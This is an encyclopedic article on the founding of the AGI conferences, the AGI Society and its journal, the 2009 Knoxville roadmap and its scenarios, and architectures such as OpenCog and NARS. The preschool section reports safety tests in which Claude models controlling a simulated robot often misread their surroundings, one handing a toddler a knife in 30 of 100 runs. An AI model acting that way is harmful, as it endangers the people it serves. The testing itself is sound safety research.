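# The AGI conferences, the AGI Society and the Journal of Artificial General Intelligence: their case for integrative architectures

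## How the conference, the journal and the society were founded, 2001 to 2011

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and act across many domains. In the 2000s a few dozen researchers, unhappy with AI systems that each did only one job, made AGI a separate field. They held a yearly conference from March 2008, started the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* (JAGI) in December 2009 and set up the AGI Society, an American non-profit, in 2011. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who ran an AI company called Novamente, and Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University in Philadelphia, helped found all three.

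Many of these researchers expected general intelligence to come from an integrative architecture. A cognitive architecture is the design of a mind's memories, processes and control, which stays fixed while the knowledge inside it changes. An integrative architecture makes several cognitive functions work together in one system, often with a different technique for each. For example, a household robot asked to fetch a cup from the kitchen has to understand the request, remember where the family keeps its cups, plan a way there, pick out a cup among the clutter, grip it without breaking it, and replan if the cupboard is empty. Nearly every one of these steps had its own subfield of AI, but no subfield covered the whole task.

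### Why the founders thought AI had left its goal

Wang (2007) writes in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field that he still updates, that AI began with the aim of building a thinking machine. The early projects that pursued this aim directly failed, and in the 1970s and 1980s most researchers turned to special-purpose solutions for particular domains. In his view, this left AI a collection of loosely related subfields with no common foundation. Between about 2004 and 2007, he saw interest in the original aim return, both among established AI researchers and in several ambitious books from outside the mainstream.

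The founders called what the field had been producing in the meantime "narrow AI", meaning systems for one task or domain that cannot carry their skill to another unless people rework them. Wang and Goertzel in 2007 described a general system as one with "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience", rather than one able to solve every kind of problem. This is a more modest aim than the name suggests, and it makes generality a matter of learning. If a narrow cup-fetching robot moves to a house where people drink from jam jars, it will fail until an engineer changes it, whereas a general one might do badly at first and then learn to fetch the jars.

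Not everyone who was working in AI at the time accepts this history. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the new term as an attempt to return to the field's original goal after projects like Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. But Joanna Bryson, who was in the field then, calls the term "a pejorative". She argues that it divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly wasting their time, and that many of the narrow goals, such as game-playing, later helped the whole field advance. This is a good objection to the tone of the founders' story, but it leaves open whether anyone was working on how to join the pieces, which was the founders' complaint.

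### The name

Mark Gubrud, a physicist, used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, before the community existed, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on how self-replicating factories and machine intelligence might set off an arms race. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could replace a person in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

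Nobody in Goertzel's circle knew of this paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI. He knew their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends to ask for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and would later co-found the AI company DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but "strong AI", the phrase the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred, seemed worse. It implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines can have minds. "General intelligence" also recalled the *g* factor, the common ability that psychologists infer from positive correlations between people's scores on different mental tests.

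Legg remembers it the same way in Google DeepMind's podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), and adds a regret. He had meant "AGI" to name a field of study, but people online soon began to ask when it would arrive, as if it were a kind of object. That use needed a definition, which he had not supplied. Wang counts at least three serious and incompatible readings of "general" within the AGI community.

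Work on the volume that Goertzel and Pennachin edited began in 2001. Goertzel dates the book to 2005 and Wang to 2006. According to Springer, its publisher, the hardcover came out on 30 November 2006 with a 2007 copyright, so Wang is right about the printed book, and library catalogues that give 2007 are following the copyright. Goertzel and Pennachin said they were naming a body of research that had not yet had a name, and that it was distinguished by its aim to engineer general intelligence "in the short term".

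### From a workshop to a society

In 2006 about 40 researchers met in Bethesda, Maryland, for a workshop organized by the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute (AGIRI). They did not agree on what AGI was or how to achieve it, but Wang writes that they shared the opinion that intelligence should be studied as a multifaceted whole. The speakers' papers became a book, *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (2007). In it, Goertzel and Wang conceded that nobody had yet written a program with even roughly human-level general intelligence, but argued that researchers now had the tools to think about one in detail.

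The next step was a proper conference. Williams (2007), in *CFP*, sent the first call for papers to a mailing list of AI researchers in April 2007. The organisers welcomed "symbolic, connectionist, evolutionary, robotic, mathematical, or integrative approaches", as well as approaches they had never heard of. (Symbolic systems work with explicit rules and facts, connectionist ones with neural networks.) Integration was one of six approaches on the list and was given no special priority. The organisers particularly wanted projects with a coherent theory of intelligence "as a whole", an engineering plan for implementing that theory on a computer, and some concrete results.

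Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis chaired the organising committee of this first conference, AGI-08. The other members were his Memphis colleagues Sidney D'Mello and Lee McCauley, Goertzel and Bruce Klein from Novamente, and Wang. Goertzel and Wang also ran the programme committee, which included members from IBM Research, Carnegie Mellon, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and Los Alamos. Klein (2007), in *CFP*, listed the sponsors that September. All but one had ties to the organisers: AGIRI, the University of Memphis, the FedEx Institute of Technology, the Institute for Intelligent Systems, and Atlantis Blue together with Novamente. The other was the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main professional body of the field that the founders were criticising.

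The meeting took place on 1–3 March 2008. In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence 2008* (2008), the editors wrote that the response had been stronger than they expected. The conference website gives 49 accepted papers, but the contents pages of *Proceedings of the First Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, Goertzel and Franklin) list 50: 32 full papers, nine short position statements and nine papers from a workshop on ethics and the future. Seven of the 32 full papers have "architecture" or "architectures" in the title. Others approach general intelligence through mathematical theories of induction or evolved neural networks, and Brian Milch argued for a system that would learn from the huge amount of text, images and video online.

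AGI-09 met in Arlington, Virginia, on 6–9 March 2009, with AAAI and Kurzweil as sponsors. Goertzel, Hitzler and Hutter (2009), in *Proceedings of the Second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*, report 67 submissions, a substantial increase on the year before. They accepted 33 as full papers and another 13 as position papers. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural-network researcher from Switzerland, gave the keynote. The conference was still the size of a specialist meeting, with 46 papers compared with 41 in Memphis, excluding the workshop there. Later that year a smaller group met in Knoxville, Tennessee, to draft a roadmap for the field.

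The journal followed in December 2009, with Wang as editor-in-chief. Its first issue opened with his two-page editorial, *What Makes JAGI Special* (Wang, 2009), and held only three other articles, one of them also by Wang (dblp, *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence, Volume 1*). According to an early description of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, a separate journal was needed because general-purpose systems raise very different problems from special-purpose ones, so the editors would judge work by its long-term potential and not by its immediate applications. This seems slightly at odds with the "short term" of the 2006 book. The two are compatible if the book meant that building should start soon and the journal meant only that it wouldn't demand useful products along the way, but an author might still wonder how soon the founders expected results.

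The organisers of AGI-08 planned to discuss a new organisation at the Memphis meeting, but the AGI Society was founded only three years later, after the conference had been held in Lugano in 2010 and at Google's headquarters in California in 2011. According to the AGI Society's *Governance* page, the Society is a non-profit registered in Delaware, and its first board dates from September 2011, shortly after the Society was founded. Goertzel was chair, Wang vice chair, Joscha Bach secretary and Matt Iklé treasurer; the other members were Itamar Arel, Marcus Hutter, Moshe Looks and Kristinn Thórisson. The AGI Society's *About* page gives its purposes as helping people who develop AGI to cooperate, promoting the study and design of such systems, holding conferences, publishing, and spreading information about AGI. The Society also became the owner of the journal. Since Goertzel chaired the conference's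 steering committee and Wang edited JAGI, the same few people now ran the conference, the journal and the Society.

### What other researchers made of it

In the opening chapter of the 2006 workshop volume, Wang and Goertzel answer eight objections, which give some idea of the criticism they were used to hearing. The objections, which probably came from different critics, are that AGI is impossible, that there is no such thing as general intelligence, that special-purpose systems do better, that ordinary AI already covers the subject, that it is too early for AGI research, that AGI is hype, that the research produces no results, and that AGI is dangerous.

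Legg told TIME in 2023 that he used to bring up AGI and its risks when interviewing applicants at DeepMind, to see how they reacted, because "a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers". More than twenty years before that interview, he had put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 50%. He says that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two leading figures in neural networks, thought him "pretty crazy" for it. The host of the Google DeepMind podcast repeats Legg's description of the subject at the time as part of the "lunatic fringe".

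He was recalling this after events had gone his way, and much of the scorn he describes was directed at forecasts. Research on whole architectures could be received more politely. AAAI let the conference use its name from the first year. *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* (Goertzel, June 2007) reports on a talk about AGI that Goertzel had just given to Google's researchers and engineers, and quotes co-founder Larry Page musing that an AI might be only a few years off. Wang's judgement that the subject had become "less taboo" in this period, though still far from popular, seems about right.

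### Three strategies for building the whole

Wang sorts the ways of building a general system into three strategies, and the cup example shows where each has problems.

In the hybrid strategy, researchers first develop each function separately, using whatever theory and technique suits it, and then connect them. Wang cites Ronald Brachman, a prominent mainstream AI researcher, for the argument in favour of this strategy, and identifies the difficulty as making the theories and techniques compatible. For example, one team's vision program might output a 70% probability that an object on a shelf is a cup, while another team's planner accepts only statements that are true or false, so someone has to write a converter. If the converter turns 70% into "true", the planner has no basis for sending the robot to look more closely, and the robot may bring back the wrong object.

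In the integrated strategy, designers settle the architecture first and then make modules to fit it, so that vision and planning share a format for uncertain beliefs from the beginning. Wang cites an argument for this from Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, who had complained that psychologists were studying the mind one small question at a time. The difficulty is to isolate the functions, specify them and coordinate them. When a robot looks at a handle and judges how to hold it, it is unclear where seeing stops and acting begins. And if a kettle half hides the cup, the vision module could use information from memory that the cup is usually there, while the memory module needs information from vision about what is on the shelf. The designer has to plan for these exchanges before any of the modules exists.

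In the unified strategy, researchers start with a single core technique and extend it step by step. If the core is a system for reasoning under uncertainty, it recognises the cup by inference from the camera's data, plans by inferring which actions would bring the cup to the living room, and learns by revising its beliefs after a failed attempt. Because all three tasks use the same technique, nothing needs translating between them. But one technique may not be versatile and extensible enough. Such a system seems well suited to reasoning from "cups are usually in the cupboard", but closing the fingers on a slippery handle takes many small, rapid corrections, and it is much less clear that inference is a good way to produce them.

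Integrative architectures in the usual sense use a different technique for each function, and the case for them rests on the hybrid and integrated strategies. Goertzel favored these strategies, and in an AGI-08 paper he and Iklé describe Novamente's engine as "an integrative AGI system". Wang favored the unified strategy. The argument he cites for it is his own, and he has spent his career on a unified reasoning system. The Society's chair and vice chair both thought that a mind needs many functions working together, but they disagreed about whether it needs many techniques.

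## The 2009 roadmap workshop and the map it published in 2012

In October 2009 a group of researchers met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to draft a roadmap for AGI. They hoped that people who disagreed about how to build a mind might still agree on what it should be able to do. Goertzel organised the meeting with Itamar Arel, who directed the university's Machine Intelligence Laboratory.

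People had been discussing the idea for about a year. John Laird and Pat Langley, who both design cognitive architectures, had held two workshops on how to evaluate human-level AI, one in Ann Arbor in late 2008 and one in Tempe, Arizona, in early 2009. The AGI Conference's *Conference Schedule* lists ten minutes for Arel on an "AGI Roadmap Project" just before the keynote at AGI-09. His presentation at a workshop after the conference prompted more discussion.

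One participant, apparently the writer and engineer J. Storrs Hall, described the Knoxville meeting a few days later in *AGI Roadmap meeting*, published by the Foresight Institute. He wrote that the main problem was that nobody knew how intelligence works, or even whether it rests on a few powerful principles or is "a huge kludge of random techniques". The group therefore began by looking for tasks that a general intelligence could do but a hand-coded narrow system could not.

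Twelve researchers wrote up the result in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), published in the spring 2012 issue of AAAI's *AI Magazine*. Their affiliations in a 2011 preprint included IBM Research, Humboldt University of Berlin, Goertzel's Novamente and Hall's Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. Goertzel, Arel and Joscha Bach also sat on the AGI Society's first board. Wang, Laird and Langley were not among the twelve.

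### The goal and the requirements

Adams and colleagues thought the greatest obstacle to progress, apart from the technical problems, was the lack of a common framework for comparing results. There were "nearly as many different AGI architectures as there are researchers in the field", and each project tested its system in its own way.

They took their end goal from Nils Nilsson, one of AI's early leaders. Nilsson had argued in 2005 that real human-level AI would mean that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated". He wanted to achieve this with a single educable system that could learn any of the jobs, rather than with thousands of special-purpose programs.

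Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had defined intelligence more exactly, as roughly the average reward that a system earns across all possible environments, with more weight on environments that a short program can describe. The authors found this useful but thought it could not settle what "human-level" means, because human intelligence is biased towards the kinds of environment in which people grow up, and nobody knew how to describe those formally. Nilsson's goal avoids this problem, since anyone can see whether a machine does a job. But a laboratory cannot use it to judge whether this year's system is closer to the goal than last year's, so the authors needed landmarks along the way.

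They started from a paper that Laird and Robert Wray gave at the 2010 AGI conference. It lists eight characteristics of the agent, its tasks and its environment, all of which apply to a robot working in a family home. The objects in the home are varied and richly structured, and they affect one another (C1). Things change, and new things turn up (C2). Some regularities play out over seconds and others over months (C3). People help the robot or get in its way (C4), and its jobs can be complex, varied and new (C5). The interactions between robot, home and job are complex but limited (C6). The robot has limited computing power (C7), and it continues to exist from one job to the next (C8).

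Laird and Wray's twelve requirements concern the architecture itself:

- **Structure (R0, R1).** The system takes on new tasks without reprogramming, and it has a symbol system, meaning internal tokens that stand for things and that it can combine.
- **Knowledge (R2 to R8).** It uses knowledge tied to particular senses, large and diverse bodies of knowledge, knowledge of differing generality, and "diverse levels of knowledge". It holds beliefs about things it cannot currently perceive, has layered knowledge of how to control its own actions, and knows something about its own thinking.
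- **Deliberation and learning (R9 to R11).** It can decide quickly or think at length, learn in many different ways, and learn bit by bit while it works.

Adams and colleagues made three changes. One added to C1 the requirement that objects have an internal structure complex enough to need flexible representations. Another added openness to C2, so that an agent cannot rely on a fixed library of objects, relations and events. For example, a cup-fetching robot that relied on a catalogue of every cup in the house would fail when a guest brought a flask.

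The change to R0 was more fundamental. Laird and Wray had required a "fixed structure for all tasks", which is close to the usual definition of a cognitive architecture. The new wording lets a system change its structure dramatically, as long as the system makes the changes itself. It therefore admits systems that grow or rewrite themselves, and the test becomes whether the system or a programmer does the work when the task changes, rather than how the system is designed.

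R1 is harder to reconcile with the authors' wish to stay neutral between methods, since many neural network researchers would have denied that their systems needed symbols. The authors called the whole list provisional. They introduced the eight characteristics as necessary, if not sufficient, for excluding narrow AI, but conceded near the end that the criteria were probably neither necessary nor sufficient.

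### The grid and the 14 areas of competence

A technology roadmap usually follows a single path from a known starting point to a known result. The workshop's participants had no agreed starting point, because each approach assumed a different one. They settled on mapping human development from birth to adulthood.

The vertical axis of the map follows the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who divided childhood into four stages. Infants up to about two learn to perceive, reach and grasp. Children from two to six learn to represent things in memory, drawings and language, but cannot yet coordinate these representations logically. From six to adolescence they master classes, numbers and basic logic, and from adolescence they can reason deductively about hypothetical events. The horizontal axis uses three ideas from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who stressed the child's social surroundings.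 In internalization, a child's speech gradually turns into silent thought. The zone of proximal development covers what a child can do with help but not yet alone. Tools of intellectual adaptation are things a culture hands down, such as books and calculators.

The resulting grid has twelve cells, with full human-level intelligence at the far end of both axes. Its weakness is that a position further to the right does not clearly mean a more advanced system, because Vygotsky's ideas do not follow one another as Piaget's stages do. A three-year-old reading a picture book with a parent is already using all three of Vygotsky's ideas.

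Adams and colleagues then listed 14 broad areas of human competence: perception, memory, attention, social interaction, planning, motivation, reasoning, actuation (moving the body and using tools), communication, learning, modelling oneself and others, emotion, building and creation, and quantitative skills. Each has several parts. Perception includes smell and taste, and motivation includes altruism and deferred gratification. Sympathy and empathy appear twice, under emotion and under modelling oneself and others. They called the list an intuitive aid for inventing tasks, and thought that regularly consulting a list mattered more than which list was used. Without one, they argued, researchers tend to pick tasks that happen to suit their test environment.

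They deliberately put these areas in no order. Researchers in developmental robotics and deep learning, they wrote, often want perception and movement to come before language and inference, while researchers who work with logic tend to start with language and inference. Any fixed order would have favored one camp. This passage counts deep learning among the approaches to AGI, and it was also one of Arel's research interests. They were therefore aware of the method that would soon dominate the field, but gave it no special prominence.

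"Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence" was not entirely neutral, however. It placed the test situations on a map of child development, which suggests that preschool abilities come before school ones. In practice, AI systems were passing school exams before any robot could reliably tidy away toys.

### Scenarios, tasks and a rule of thumb

A task means little without a setting. The 2012 paper gives the example of teams that had built self-driving cars to cross a desert and had to rethink a good deal when the next competition took place in a city. The paper therefore uses "scenarios", each of which combines a set of tasks with an environment and assumptions about how the system interacts with it.

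The authors announce seven scenarios, but only six have headings in the article: general video-game learning, preschool learning, reading comprehension, story or scene comprehension, school learning, and the Wozniak test, in which a robot makes coffee in a stranger's home. The map of scenarios has a seventh label, "Human-Level AGI (Nilsson)". This may be the missing scenario, although elsewhere the authors treat Nilsson's goal as the roadmap's destination.

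Some scenarios let researchers put off hard parts such as vision or fine motor control by using a rough substitute, or even a hidden human assistant, until better components existed. This was practical because it allowed groups to work in parallel. But much of the case for integrative architectures was that perception, memory and action depend on one another, and a human assistant who tells the system what is on the table removes that dependence.

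Each scenario was supposed to have a full set of tasks covering all 14 areas, with a way of scoring each task. The paper gives ten examples. In one, from the preschool scenario, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam watches, then moves it to a blue box while Sam is out of the room, and the system has to say where Sam thinks the ball is. In another, a coffee-making robot has to work with incomplete equipment and recognize, for instance, that a drip pot works without its top but a percolator does not. The ten examples involve seven of the 14 areas, and none comes from the video-game, reading or story scenarios.

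Adams and colleagues saw that an obvious way to cheat was to write a separate narrow program for every task and add a "big switch statement", a piece of code that identifies the task and starts the matching program. They did not want to encourage this approach, although they did not rule out that human intelligence works in a similar way. They also argued that each narrow program would have to learn a great deal, since many of the areas involve learning and generalization. To make it harder to prepare a program for each case, they recommended broad families of tasks and environments that nobody fixes in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool.

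This is a reasonable defence against crude cheating, but programs that learn separately can still fail to share what they have learned. If the coffee program learns that the family keeps its cups above the sink, the washing-up program has to learn it again. A test suite detects this failure only if some tasks depend on knowledge the system gained during others.

The authors offered a rule of thumb for measuring progress. A system that did well on tasks from 25 percent of the areas, in several scenarios, would show interesting progress. At 50 percent its makers could claim very substantial progress, and at 90 percent they would be "almost there". With 14 areas, these thresholds come to about 4, 7 and 13 areas.

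The rule does not specify what score counts as doing well, how many tasks an area needs, or how many scenarios make "several". It also gives each area the same weight, so quantitative skills count as much as all of learning, even though the list includes only counting, small-number arithmetic, comparison and simple measurement under quantitative skills.

Suppose one team's program covers memory, reasoning, planning, communication, learning, quantitative skills and modelling others, and another team's robot covers the remaining seven areas. Each scores 50 percent. If the teams join the two with a switch, the combination scores 100 percent, though neither half can use the other's knowledge. Laird and Wray had given a related warning that an architecture that meets some of the requirements may be impossible to extend to the rest without losing the ones it already meets. If they are right, a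 system that covers 7 of the 14 areas could be useless as a starting point for covering all 14. Adams and colleagues quoted the warning and left the problem to individual research groups.

The authors admitted that they had no precise measure and said they were offering a map, not a contest. A contest would have forced them to rank the tasks and so choose between approaches.

### What came of it

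The AGI Conference planned a workshop on the subject, called "Roadmap and Future of AI", for its March 2010 meeting in Lugano. The 2012 article ends with a call for collaborators to describe the scenarios in more detail, refine the list of areas, and create the tasks and metrics. A full set of tasks and metrics does not seem to have followed, at least not one that other groups adopted as a common test.

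Others later drew up their own roadmaps. GoodAI, a Prague company founded by the game developer Marek Rosa, published a framework in 2016 that treats intelligence as the ability to acquire skills that narrow the search for solutions to problems. Its researchers wanted a system to learn such skills gradually, each building on earlier ones. The Knoxville group had refused to impose that kind of ordering.

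In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published *A Definition of AGI*, which comes closest to the percentage rule. They divided human cognition into ten areas worth 10 percent each, wrote tests for them, and scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27 percent and its successor, GPT-5, at a little under 60 percent. Partial credit within each area makes this much more informative than counting areas. But the ten areas include no physical skills, so a system that can't pick up a cup could still score 100 percent.

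### How the scenarios have fared

**Video games.** The roadmap proposed a system that could learn many games from the picture, sound and score alone, including games its makers had never seen. It said even *Pong* might be too hard at first. But in 2013 DeepMind researchers trained neural networks to play seven Atari games from the screen image and the score. In 2015 they extended the method to 49 games and matched or approached a professional tester on more than half of them. They used the same design for every game but trained a new network each time, so skill at one game did not carry over to another. By 2025 general-purpose language models could finish long commercial games such as *Pokémon* with the help of extra software, but the internet is full of guides to those games. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of small unfamiliar games, is closer to what the roadmap proposed.

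**Preschool.** In this scenario a robot or a virtual character would move between a table of blocks, a circle of chairs for conversation, a ball-play area and a corner for acting. The scenario appealed because a small child's day already mixes perception, movement, language and social life. Language models can now handle the conversation and written puzzles like the one about Sam and the ball, but they are much less reliable at acting on what they understand. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations, first with written descriptions and then in control of a simulated robot. In writing, the models nearly always behaved well. With the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed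 the situations to bring out failures, so the figure doesn't show how often this would happen in a real home. Still, the preschool was meant to expose this kind of gap between written answers and actions. The researchers also point to progress by Astra, a general-purpose model not built specifically for robots, which beat state-of-the-art robot-control models at handling objects.

**Reading.** The system would work through the grade-school reading curriculum, starting with picture books, where much of the story is in the pictures. It would take the same assessments as the children. The authors expected the hardest part to be the critic's role, which means judging a writer's purpose, fairness and accuracy. AI passed this level some years ago. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 710 out of 800 on the reading and writing part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and current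 models can read pictures as well as text.

**Stories and scenes.** A system would watch a film or cartoon and retell it in words, or turn a written story into something like a film. Commercial models now do both. The roadmap also proposed giving children and machines the same material and comparing them, which would show whether a machine that retells a story fluently understands the plot as a child does.

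**School.** The roadmap describes an agent that attends a real high-school class as a figure on a large screen, with software or hidden staff turning speech and gestures into symbols for it. AI has since gone well past high-school level on academic results. In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a very difficult contest for school students. But the roadmap's sample task required the agent to start with a few basic concepts and learn the rest from the textbook, step by step. A model trained on thousands of textbooks can pass the exam without ever learning this way. The roadmap also included plans to survey the classmates and measure whether the agent's presence helped them learn, and exam scores can't substitute for either.

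Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said in a 2007 interview that he doubted a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Hall, if he is the participant who wrote the Foresight Institute post, turned the remark into a test. A robot arrives at the door of a home whose owner has no connection with its makers. It must knock or ring, explain itself, find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the owner's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. He guessed that a ten-year-old could do this in most homes after a week of practice.

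He first called the coffee test a "pons asinorum" for AGI with a body, after the old name for an early geometry theorem that separates beginners who can go on from those who cannot. The 2012 paper gave it a much higher status, as the equivalent of a Turing test, because narrow AI usually starts from a problem that someone has already defined, whereas this robot "has to find the problems as well as to solve them".

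The test is also hard because every step has to work. If it had ten steps, and a robot managed each one 95 percent of the time but couldn't recover from mistakes, it would finish about 60 percent of its visits (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60).

No developer seems to have announced a pass by early December 2026. The nearest large trial came in September, when the American company Figure sent humanoid robots into 30 homes around San Francisco that had not been used in their training. The robots tidied toys, folded towels and made beds, and completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 percent, as Bernard (2026) reports in *Ce robot a fait le ménage dans des dizaines de maison*. A robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to get any credit, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as failure, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. The same network without its initial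 training on a large collection of human behaviour completed only 9 percent.

This is impressive for a machine in an unfamiliar house, and the researchers who published the map in 2012 would probably have been surprised by it. It is still some way from their test, because Figure had trained the robots on those three chores in other places. The robots did not have to work out what the job was, question the owner or learn to use an unfamiliar coffee machine. Experts told CBS News, in *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, that wide use of humanoids in homes is still years away. Meanwhile, some developers are training robots to handle coffee. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a man who trains humanoids by remote control and can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup.

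## The architectures that the conference and the journal put forward, from 2008

The roadmap described what a general system should be able to do and left its design to individual groups. Several groups presented their designs at the conference and in the journal. Goertzel, who led the OpenCog project, made the most ambitious case for integration, claiming that OpenCog's parts would work well only together.

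### OpenCog and cognitive synergy

David Hart and Goertzel introduced OpenCog at AGI-08 as a software framework for "integrative" AGI. Much of its code came from Novamente's engine, large parts of which became open source that year. The engine had replaced Webmind, a late-1990s attempt to run huge numbers of software agents across the internet. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) blame Webmind's failure on the computers and networks of the time.

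*CogPrime* (Goertzel, 2012) describes the complete mind that Goertzel hoped to build on OpenCog. He thought that human-like intelligence depends on structures that emerge across everything a system knows. In his view, no single known algorithm produces these structures; a combination might, but nobody had yet found the right one. The parts of the brain evolved together, whereas AI researchers had developed their vision, logic and learning programs separately, from different theories and for different tasks. He thought these programs lacked "cognitive synergy", in which the parts of a system help one another past their bottlenecks.

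The design centres on the Atomspace, a network that holds what the system knows. Its nodes stand for things such as "cup" and "cupboard", and its links stand for relations such as "is usually in". Goertzel calls both Atoms. A link can point to another link, so the network can record that Anna *believes* the cup is in the cupboard. Atoms also carry numbers for how probable a statement is and how much attention it deserves.

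Three processes do much of the work on this network:

- Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) draws uncertain conclusions, either forward from known facts or backward from a goal.
- MOSES learns small programs, such as a procedure for stacking blocks, by a kind of evolution. It generates many candidates, keeps the ones that work best and varies them.
- ECAN allocates attention as if it were money. An Atom with high short-term importance gets processing time, one with high long-term importance stays in memory, and importance spreads along the links to related Atoms.

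Other processes search for recurring patterns or blend old concepts into new ones. Goertzel planned to attach a deep-learning system called DeSTIN to handle vision and fine movement.

PLN and MOSES share a weakness in that the possibilities they must search multiply quickly. Ten instructions with 20 choices for each give 20^10 possible programs, or about ten trillion, and chains of reasoning multiply in much the same way. Goertzel accepted that neither process could cope alone, but argued that each could narrow the other's search. For example, PLN may have too little information about an Atom to estimate whether a line of reasoning through it is worth pursuing. MOSES can then look for patterns among related items, which PLN can use in its estimate. PLN can also draw analogies between a new programming problem and old ones, so that MOSES doesn't start from nothing.

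Goertzel (2017), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, expressed this as an inequality. Process A has synergy with process B when it is often true that

cost of translating the problem from A to B + cost of solving it in B + cost of translating the answer back ≪ cost of solving it in A.

Suppose that PLN would need 1,000 steps to solve a problem and MOSES would need 100. If translation takes 50 steps each way, using MOSES takes only 200 steps in total. If translation takes 500 steps each way, the total is 1,100 and PLN should continue alone. The argument therefore depends on translation taking few steps, which the shared Atomspace is meant to make possible. The hybrid strategy has the same difficulty with the converter between its vision program and planner, but PLN and MOSES have to exchange half-finished problems as well as results.

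### One problem, step by step

Goertzel's own example from 2012 is a robot in a preschool whose teacher tells it to build something with blocks that she hasn't seen before. It is a thought experiment about a finished system, and he warns that the real processes would overlap, but the main events go roughly like this:

1. The robot interprets the request and retrieves memories of earlier building sessions that pleased people.
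2. Pleasing the teacher is one of its built-in goals, so that goal receives a large share of ECAN's currency. PLN has already concluded that building things tends to earn approval, and the robot starts to experiment, partly in an internal simulation.
3. The robot's records show that new concepts often surprise people. Concept blending therefore gets more attention and, among a lot of useless combinations, produces a "car-man".
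4. The car-man needs arms. MOSES searches for a procedure that makes an arm out of blocks, while PLN or the simulation estimates how well each candidate would work.
5. PLN predicts that a tall, thin version may fall over. When an attempt does fail, its Atoms lose short-term importance but can keep their long-term importance, so the robot can come back to the idea later.
6. The robot finishes a figure with four wheels, a torso, arms and a head, and asks whether the teacher likes it. She asks what it is, and it tells her.

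Nearly every process has a role in the story. But the story depends on the assumption that the robot can pick out the car-man from the useless combinations before the teacher loses patience, and that is most of the task's difficulty. Goertzel acknowledged this gap. He called his reasons for expecting the synergies "essentially qualitative", and said that his team had proved no theorems about them and had seen them only in simple cases. Five years later he still described his account of how they would arise in this design as "hand-wavy".

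### LIDA's cycle

LIDA, the architecture of Stan Franklin's group in Memphis, also combines many functions, but it organises them around a cycle that repeats several times a second. It draws on the psychologist Bernard Baars's theory that the mind has a "global workspace", where one item at a time becomes available to every part of the mind.

In each cycle, LIDA first combines what it senses with relevant memories to form a picture of the current situation. Different pieces of that picture then compete for attention, and the system broadcasts the winner to every module. Finally, it uses the broadcast to select an action and to learn. If a robot is reaching for a cup and steam starts to pour from the kettle beside it, the steam should win the next competition, and the robot should pull back its hand. Planning a route to the kitchen takes many cycles. Nodes and links are the "common currency"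 between the modules, according to the LIDA group's description, which Wang reproduces, much as Atoms are in OpenCog.

The journal published a good deal about LIDA. *Conceptual Commitments of AGI Systems* (Dindo, Marshall and colleagues, 2014) collected commentaries on the assumptions behind LIDA, and in it Laird and Wang discussed the assumptions behind other systems.

### The dissenters: NARS and AIXI

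Wang had worked on Novamente's engine, but he followed the unified strategy in his Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS). He assumed that a mind never has enough knowledge, time or memory, so every belief in NARS is open to revision.

Each belief in NARS has two numbers. The frequency is the share of the evidence that supports the belief, and the confidence is usually n/(n+1), where n is the amount of evidence. If a robot has found a cup in the cupboard on three visits out of four, its belief that cups are there has frequency 0.75 and confidence 0.8. After 30 successes in 40 visits, the frequency is still 0.75 but the confidence is about 0.98, so finding the cupboard empty once will change the belief much less. The system reasons in small steps and can stop after any of them, which matters when time is short. Wang extends the logic in four stages, each with a richer language and more rules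 of inference. He acknowledges the criticism that his idea of generality is vague and that such a system might not resemble a human in behaviour or ability.

Hutter started from a definition of ideal behaviour, a mathematical agent called AIXI. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far. It gives a program of length *L* bits the weight 2^(−*L*), so a program ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. The definition does not include memory modules, attention or language.

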